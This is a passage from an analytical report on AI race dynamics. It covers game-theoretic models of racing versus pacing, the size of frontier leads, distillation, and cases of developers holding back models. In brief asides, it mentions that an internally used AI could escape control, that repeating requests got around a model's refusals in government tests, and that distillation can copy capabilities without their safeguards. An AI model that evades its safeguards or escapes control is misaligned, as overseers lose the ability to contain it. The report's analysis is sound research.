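| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

A firm that races instead of pacing goes faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When the hazard is below this lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, even though racing may destroy them. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the full gain from a firm's own extra speed. It applies when the rival will race whatever the firm does, so the rival's progress reduces the firm's profit growth by the same amount whether the firm races or paces. Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather that both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down.

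Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival always races and the leader resumes racing once the two are level, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader for each unit of its initial profits. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races.

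The difference is only about 1.5%, and a safety-focused leader might well accept it. But the follower would then overtake at full speed, and the frontier would have been safe for 0.2 units of time. If the follower instead kept to the leader's pace after catching up, the same formulas would make slowing down worth about 0.370 to the leader, which is clearly better than racing. The leader gives up its entire lead in both cases, so whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on what the follower does after catching up.

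A bigger lead gives a developer more time for safety, but the developer also loses more by giving up that lead. The companies with the most time for safety may therefore have the weakest commercial reason to use it. With these numbers, a leader more than about 0.29 units ahead does better by racing than by slowing down immediately, even if the follower would pace after catching up. The windfall clause had a similar problem, since the leader gained less from cooperating as its lead grew.

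These firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. They also show that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either firm stops pacing. This works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together. It also requires each firm to notice when the other stops pacing.

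### Why a hidden lead makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's new systems stay hidden for a fixed time, L, before it deploys them. Only deployed systems earn profits or create danger. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains L(1 − g) units of capability before the rival finds out. The rival can race in response, but it can't undo the lead, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

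If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing can't hold, however short the lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because racing isn't worth the danger even when the rival doesn't notice. Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only up to some maximum lag, provided the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff. In the example, if the hazard is constant at 0.9 above the threshold, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time, in which a cheater would get 0.30 units ahead. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum lag is only about 0.09, so even a short period of secrecy can lead each firm to abandon its restraint when the danger is moderate.

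When a lead is private, rivals can't tell whether the leader has slowed down or is building a bigger lead, so they have less reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

Visibility doesn't guarantee restraint, because in this version of the model racing together remains an equilibrium however short the lag is. The model also treats a hidden system as harmless, although an AI that a company uses internally for research could already do damage or escape control.

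### One developer's restraint among three

Gan quantifies what happens if one developer slows down alone. In the model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them hope to earn.

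Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety work at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. The developers also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

The racing hurdle is the reduction in hazard that a developer requires before it will delay another month. With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a parameter κ for how much the prize depends on speed, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. In the baseline, it is about 8.3% a month: 0.25% because later profits are worth less, 0.5% because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and 7.5% because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize. Under a common rule, the hurdle is only 0.25%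 because all developers slow down together and none falls behind.

Three racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximized their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. It would also cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, nearly halting it. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

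These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The paper is a preprint, and Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the prize's effect on developers' hurry, rather than measuring it, so that they would put half of their computing power into research. The 7.5% is therefore the value needed to explain this assumed behaviour, not evidence that the behaviour is realistic. When Gan recalculates the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%, and the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month.

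The calculation most relevant to a careful company limits one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The last column shows the resulting fall in risk as a percentage of the fall if the same limit applied to all three.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
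|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In this table, the rivals slow down a little, which is better than racing to catch up, but most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained developer's own systems. If that developer cut its research to 0.06% and the rivals didn't react, the risk would fall to about 61%. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

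Such restraint also greatly reduces the developer's chance of winning the prize. By the paper's formulas, a developer at 0.06% finishes the takeoff period about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning falls from a third to roughly 1%. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race. At 10%, the developer finishes about ten months after its rivals and still has a 19% chance of winning, but the risk falls by only seven percentage points.

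Gan's developers start level, so none of them has a lead to use up by slowing down. A company that began ten months ahead could presumably slow to about 10% of its normal speed and still finish at around the same time as its rivals. This is a reason to want a lead, but a lead wouldn't by itself make slowing down do much for the safety of the field.

A careful company also can't count on its rivals slowing down at all. When one developer holds back slightly, each of the others has a better chance of the prize and therefore more to lose, which encourages it to slow down. But it also faces a closer contest with the remaining developers, which encourages it to speed up. Gan shows that with N developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whether it wins or not, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With three developers, the threshold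 is three times that value. The prize in the baseline is exactly that large, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. With four developers, the threshold is eight times that value.

### What slows the race in this model

The three developers race mostly because of the prize. If speed no longer affected who won it, they would cut capability research to 0.33% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. This change achieves 91% of the gain from the common rule. That share depends on the order of the calculation, though. If each developer first counts all of the hazard from its own research, removing speed's effect on who wins accounts for only 39% of the total gain.

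The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four. As in the Armstrong model, a careful company that joins the race initially increases the risk.

Gan finds that open source would slow the race to the pace of the common rule. In its ideal form, every developer publishes its capability findings at once, so all work from the same frontier. No developer can get ahead, and each one's research moves everyone towards the danger, so each takes into account all of the hazard it adds. This is almost the opposite of the case for a careful leader, because the field becomes safer when leads are impossible.

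This does not support publishing AI models as companies do today. A late release gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private gives a company a reason to speed up again. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. It includes only the danger from the developers' own frontier systems, so it does not cover someone using openly available AI to make a weapon.

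Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord does not limit speed, so each developer has as much to gain from hurrying as before. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, but capability research would rise from 50% to 75% of computing power. The risk would be about 4% with the same safety share and a common rule on speed. Gan's calculation does not cover how well the Accord's monitoring would work.

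### The Saviour's Trap

Fudenberg and Koh assume two identical firms, and Gan assumes that developers moving at the same speed are equally dangerous. But the argument for a careful leader usually starts from the belief that one company is safer than the others. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) examines how this belief affects a winner-take-all race between two rivals.

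In a hypothetical example, deploying a powerful AI lowers a developer's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe would lower it by 100, whoever caused it. If two rivals each have a 50% chance of deploying safely, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 50 whichever goes first. That loss therefore doesn't affect a developer's choice to go first, however bad a catastrophe would be. The developer prefers to go first whenever a 50% chance of the prize is worth more than 10, which means whenever the prize is above 20.

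Now suppose the developer believes it has a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival has only a 40% chance. If the rival goes first, the expected harm is 60. If the developer goes first, it is 50 plus the cost of 10, which is also 60, so the developer is willing to deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. If the harm from a catastrophe were 200 instead of 100, the developer would accept up to 10 in extra cost to go first.

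Tan calls this added incentive the saviour premium. It equals the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety, so it is largest for people who are very worried about AI and think their competitors are careless. In the example with a harm of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. At any lower value, the developer deploys a system that it expects to do more harm than good, because it thinks its rival's would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If each rival thinks it is the safer one, both are in this region, even though at least one of them is wrong.

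Tan names Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk as people who have justified acceleration this way. Amodei would presumably reject the description, since he denies that his strategy is a rush to be first.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the developer waits. If the prize is worth 50, the developer's expected value is −35 if it deploys and −60 if it lets the rival deploy. If nobody deploys, both get 0. The developer should therefore wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will go ahead is below about 58%. The trap arises only if the developer believes its rival is less safe and has considerable confidence that the rival won't hold back. That confidence may be justified, but a company that wants to be first also has a motive to believe it.

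This explains why a greater danger never slows the race in Tan's model but can in Fudenberg and Koh's. In Tan's model, waiting can't prevent the catastrophe because someone else will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down reduces the danger while it is ahead, and a rival that catches up may have good reason to slow down too.

### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

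Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy undermines restraint. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what teams use information for.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once and cannot respond later to what its rivals do. A team that can see its rivals therefore learns only whether they are close enough to make cutting corners worthwhile. The model has no mutual restraint that secrecy could destroy.

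*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats capability as the result of a firm's ongoing choices. Each firm can tell from its rival's progress whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace, and the prospect of a response keeps the rival at that pace. When Fudenberg and Koh add the lag, both firms start level and know it, so neither can be alarmed by discovering that its rival is closer than it thought.

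One model is about knowing a rival's position and the other is about knowing its conduct, but in practice the same disclosure tends to reveal both. If a leader publishes test results for an unreleased system, its competitors learn how far behind they are and whether the leader has slowed down. Learning how far behind they are could set off a race among companies that are already trying to win. Learning whether the leader has slowed down matters most to companies that would hold back if others did. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

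In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, firms that can see each other's conduct perfectly do stop, but possibly very late. For example, if another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 4%, the firm may continue until that month carries a 4% chance of disaster. If news of a rival's stop travels very slowly, the firms may never stop, because neither would respond to the other soon enough to make stopping worthwhile.

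Faster news also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. Both firms race until disaster when trust in the rival's rationality is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high. At an intermediate level of trust, improving monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, and this removes the equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when monitoring becomes faster still. A company that becomes somewhat more transparent may therefore get little restraint in return, or even less than before.

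Tan expects the effect of verification to change over the course of a race. If a leader can confirm that its rival is far from having a deployable system, it can take its time over safety, as the case for a careful leader requires. But near the end, a follower that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan proposes combining verification with a promise to share the prize, as under a windfall clause.

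### Safety progress from outside the race

None of these models fully tests whether a lead can produce more safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, even if the leader pauses or has better systems to study. Gan fixes the share of computing power for safety and lets knowledge grow with time, so a developer that slows down learns no more in a month than one that races. In these models the leader can help only by waiting, whereas Amodei and others argue that it would use the time to learn things that nobody else could.

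The models do give some idea of what would happen if a leader could speed up safety progress. Suppose the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example is constant at 0.4. If the threshold rises at half the speed of racing, the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms can't sustain pacing. At 0.7 times racing speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing becomes possible. At 0.9 times, the upper cutoff falls to 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research that moved the threshold this much would reduce a given danger and also give self-interested companies a reason to slow down.

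In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive for everyone would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept their old speed. But they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. They speed up because another month of delay now removes less risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress has the opposite effect because firms that stay on the threshold can grow more quickly, so they give up less by pacing.

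Both calculations assume that every developer gets the full improvement. A better test would let a leader choose how much safety work to do with its extra time, and let followers benefit from only part of that work. Tan has begun to study a version in which rivals choose how much to invest in safety. The preliminary analysis suggests that they would invest different amounts, and that the resulting differences in safety would be enough to create the Saviour's Trap.

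## How long leads last and how rivals close them

The size of the lead matters a great deal in most of the race models, and real leads are small. The top American developers overtake one another every few weeks or months, and the best Chinese developers have usually been about six months behind them. These figures depend heavily on how people measure a lead, and they leave out private leads.

### Changes at the top

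The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's article on Epoch's analysis, OpenAI's o1 held the top spot for the next-longest time, just over three months. The top spot changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

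This makes companies' leads look shorter than they are, because a company's new model sometimes replaces its own earlier model at the top. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data up to a later date, counts 12 times that the top place passed from one company to another. Since GPT-4 lost its place, companies have held the lead for a little under three months on average.

A model can also lose the top place to one that is hardly better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out between February and April 2026 and scored between 156.1 and 156.6. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score covers more than ten points. Even if the scores were exact, the three models would be only about two weeks of progress apart, because the frontier was rising by about one point a month at the time.

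Release schedules explain much of the turnover. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. This is almost exactly the median stay at the top, so a seven-week stay may reflect little more than the release of a newer model.

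### How far behind followers are

A better measure of a lead is how long a follower takes to match the leader. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two versions. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A company that wants to use up its lead needs to know the forward-looking gap, but that requires a forecast, so nearly all published figures are backward-looking. The two gaps are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress.

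Researchers have mostly measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Many of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so this lag is also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China. It is little help in estimating the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

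Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six months on a stricter test that requires the open-weight model to have the higher score.

By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at least five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. The average difference in score between open-weight and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same set of scores can therefore support estimates of a four-,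 six- or eight-month lag.

Public benchmarks probably understate lags, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason. In a separate comparison of countries, it found that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

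The best evidence on dangerous skills is about hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Followers may therefore catch up on short tasks before long ones, though AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

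More recent results are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the next version, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on hacking tests. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed models on a test of reasoning from photographs about furniture assembly.

Amodei gives a similar estimate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that he wrote in the essay announcing the six-week delay that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that he had given the same range in May for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios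 took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink.

However, K3 did much worse when British and American government institutes jointly tested its hacking skills, as The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire put the lag at about six months, which matches the lower end of Amodei's estimate for hacking. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China had to push the frontier forward itself.

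### What release dates hide

All of these lags depend on when developers released their models. The time between two releases is a good measure of a lead only if both developers waited equally long after finishing their models. Otherwise, it can overstate or understate the lead, as two invented cases show.

| Case | Leader finishes | Leader releases | Follower finishes | Follower releases | Gap between releases | Actual gap |
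|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader waits longer | January | May | June | July | 2 months | 5 months |
| The follower waits longer | March | April | April | August | 4 months | 1 month |

American AI developers, who lead their Chinese rivals, probably also wait longer to release their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, though this is the author's personal estimate, not a measurement.

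American developers may all have unreleased models, so there is less reason to expect their release dates to consistently overstate or consistently understate the lead of one over another. If two of them release models three months apart, they could be tied, or one could be six months ahead.

The gap between releases can also shrink because the leader has become more careful and waits longer to release its models. Cloutier and colleagues consider this explanation for their finding that open-weight models now catch up faster, but they reject it because long delays are not new. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of the related model Fable, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026.

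### What distillation transfers

A developer that is behind can train its model on a stronger model's answers to many questions and tasks, which lets it skip some of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like.

Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee about reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Chinese companies had distilled their models in breach of their terms of service. The most detailed report came from Anthropic, which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to ChinaTalk, about 13 million of these were MiniMax's and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own. ChinaTalk also describes a campaign by Alibaba in September 2026 with 151 million exchanges.

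The three American companies identified the culprits themselves, and they have a commercial interest in the accusation. CFR reports that the White House has also said Moonshot trained K3 on data it took illicitly from American developers. The joint government test of K3 doesn't settle the matter, because it measured what the model could do, not how it was trained. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does so much better on general benchmarks than on hacking.

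A DeepSeek experiment shows why a copy could be uneven. The company used its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Anson Ho collects the results in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Size here means the number of parameters a model uses at a time. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains advanced science questions.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
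|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model a fifth the size of R1 kept nearly all of R1's ability on MATH but scored almost a third lower on GPQA. Ho adds that distilled models often do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, especially at recalling facts. A model usually also needs a lot of training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and the follower has to do that training itself. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model with several times less computing power, but not with ten times less.

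The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, ChinaTalk reports. It also estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the 13 months represent four doublings of 3.25 months each, so 6.5 months is two doublings, or a fourfold saving in compute. That fits Ho's "several times", but the two estimates aren't independent, since both rely partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

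ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind the United States if its developers could not learn from American models and methods, and that this learning shortens the gap by a little more than 6.5 months in total. If that is right, it removes about half of the lead that American compute would otherwise provide.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping the government testers with hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's tests, but repeating the request a few times got around the refusals. A leader's capabilities may therefore spread to followers even if none of its safety work does, which is the opposite of what the argument for a careful leader depends on.

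Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this has reduced the data distillers can collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects people to find ways around its safeguards. Coding ability is also harder to protect than mathematical reasoning, because customers have to see the code they are paying for.

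### Ideas, people, theft and cheaper training

Followers would catch up even without distillation. Once a company shows that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several companies released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers.

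According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open-weight model to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview, although R1 didn't fully catch up. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, but the figure for o1 is speculative.

Published research and staff who change employers spread the details. Ho doubts that staff moves favour followers much, since researchers also move to the companies with the most compute, which pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after he adjusts for the cost of living. Followers can also save money by waiting. According to ChinaTalk, companies that sell training data and practice tasks to the leading developers often sell them more widely a few months later, at far lower prices.

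Copying takes time, however. Ho points out that even if a follower knew exactly how a new model worked on the day it came out, training its own might still take three months. The median model holds the top place for about seven weeks, so the company that overtakes it was almost certainly training its own model before the leader's came out. Better secrecy might keep Chinese developers further behind, but it probably wouldn't lengthen leads much among the top American developers, because they are working on similar things at the same time.

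If someone stole a model's weights, the developer's lead could disappear overnight, because the thief could skip training and would need only enough chips to run the model. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in its October 2026 stock-market prospectus that it delayed pretraining to better protect against such theft. The delay therefore reduced Anthropic's lead in order to protect what remained of it.

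The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and data. We can roughly calculate how fast it falls by comparing two pairs of models, using Epoch AI's published scores and compute estimates.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Training operations (trillion trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133 | 3.3 |
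| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 33 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 145 | 4.4 |

In the first pair, the later model came 21 months after the earlier one and outperformed it with less than a sixth of the compute, so the compute needed fell almost threefold per year. In the second pair, it fell to less than a seventh in ten months, or about elevenfold per year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model in a little over two years at the slower rate, or in about 11 months at the faster one.

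The true rate is uncertain because these are pairs in which the follower did well, and their savings may come partly from distillation rather than better algorithms. But if the leader stops, even a follower with no new compute and no access to the leader's models will eventually catch up, because training a model of a given capability takes less and less compute.

### Could leads get longer?

Compute is the most obvious reason to expect longer leads. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Ho. He thinks export controls and China's difficulties in making advanced chips will probably keep the capability gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening.

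AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China is only three to six months behind, even though the United States has about five times as much compute. It attributes this partly to both countries dividing their chips among many companies and uses. It predicts that the gap will stay about the same size.

A national advantage in chips doesn't give one careful American company a lead over the others, though. Ho's figures show that OpenAI outspends Anthropic on compute, so compute may keep Anthropic ahead of Z.ai without helping it against OpenAI.

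Developers could also lengthen their leads by withholding models. ChinaTalk's example is American developers keeping every new model in-house for an extra six months. If following American models saves Chinese developers about six months, they lose roughly as much as they gain, because they have only older models to learn from. The gap between public releases would shrink, but the actual gap in capability might stay the same or even grow. Withholding works much less well for a single developer. If only Anthropic withheld its best model, followers could still learn from OpenAI's or Google's.

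Automated research could have the largest effect. A company whose best AI speeds up its own research can use that AI before anyone else, and may get further ahead. Suppose a follower is six months behind. The leader's private AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast, and the follower's weaker AI makes its own 1.25 times as fast. After a year, the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old speed and the follower 15, so the gap has grown from six months of progress to nine. At its new speed, the follower needs 7.2 months to reach the leader's position at that point. The lead has grown by half in capability but by only a fifth in time.

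If automated research made a leading company and a follower six months behind it both 1.5 times as fast, the amount of progress separating them would stay the same, but the follower would cover it in four months instead of six. Automated research therefore shortens a lead unless it helps the leader considerably more than the follower.

It is unclear how much more the use of AI in AI research will help leaders. In April 2026, Ho described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, but its rivals have coding models too. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, worries that distillation will give Chinese developers capable AI research assistants just as they start to matter, and notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models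 helped train itself. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated research.

So far, the measurements don't show that leads are getting consistently longer or shorter.

| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
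| Lag of open-weight models on hacking tests (AISI) | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (2026) |
| Time for open-weight models to match the first closed model of a new kind (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months (reasoning models) | 4.8 and 6 months (agents) |

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use benchmarks from each to measure how long open-weight models took to match the model that began that era. They conclude that this time halves with every era. They base this on three eras and on benchmarks they chose partly by taste. For the latest era, the time fell to 4.8 months from 8.5, which is close to half, but it is six months if the era starts with GPT-5.2, their alternative starting point. They also say they prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own work, although K3 may score higher on their tests.

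The results don't necessarily conflict, because a follower can copy a given breakthrough faster than before while the leader moves on just as quickly. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) records that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on a widely used index from the firm Artificial Analysis. This matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI, the American government institute that took part in the test of K3, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed models.

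Some of the largest jumps AISI has seen in hacking ability came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Epoch later found a lag of six to seven months, which could mean the gap has since widened, but Epoch used different tests.

### What three, six or twelve months allow

Companies rarely say how long particular safety work takes, but they have given or revealed some figures.

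| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay to improve security and alignment before training its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Studying a new model before it helps to build the next one, as Amodei proposes | 60–90 days |
| From the end of training to release for Mythos and Fable | About 114 days |
| From the end of training to release for GPT-4 | 218 days |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk | 1–2 years |

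The two release delays include commercial preparation as well as safety testing, so they are upper limits on how long the testing took.

With a three-month lead, a developer can improve its security or study one new model before using it for research. But if its rivals keep going and each new model needs a six-week delay, the lead is gone after two models. A six-month lead would cover a delay like the one for Mythos, with about two months to spare, but not a delay as long as GPT-4's.

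Defenders also have roughly six months before open-weight models offer today's best hacking skills without safeguards. They can use the leading closed models to find and repair software flaws in that time, but the repairs have to reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Some software makers may therefore have to change how they distribute updates, which could take longer than repairing the flaws.

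A twelve-month lead would leave time to test a model for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4, fix the problems found and test it again. Twelve months is the low end of the one or two years that Amodei wants. It is also unclear how much of a lead over another country anyone would agree to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the current one, the lead will never provide time for safety work.

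OpenAI is the only developer known to have had a lead this long. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and no rival publicly overtook the model until February 2024, about a year and a half later. But most of that period fell in 2023 or earlier, when, in Amodei's view, models were still too weak for extra time to help alignment researchers much.

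## Finished models held back by a developer that was ahead

Developers that seemed to be ahead have held back a finished model at least three times. OpenAI delayed GPT-4, and Anthropic delayed the first Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each company kept using its model internally during the delay, so none of these is an example of a developer slowing its own research.

### Claude before ChatGPT

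Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company later explained in *Core views on AI safety* that it didn't want to speed up the field by showing what such a model could do. Anthropic began to release Claude once the best public models were closer to it in capability.

Claude was probably better than any chatbot the public could use in mid-2022, but Anthropic couldn't see what its competitors had built but not released. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT that the model behind it had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI finished GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022. If Anthropic ever had a private lead over OpenAI, it lasted a few months at most, and Anthropic held Claude back long after it ended.

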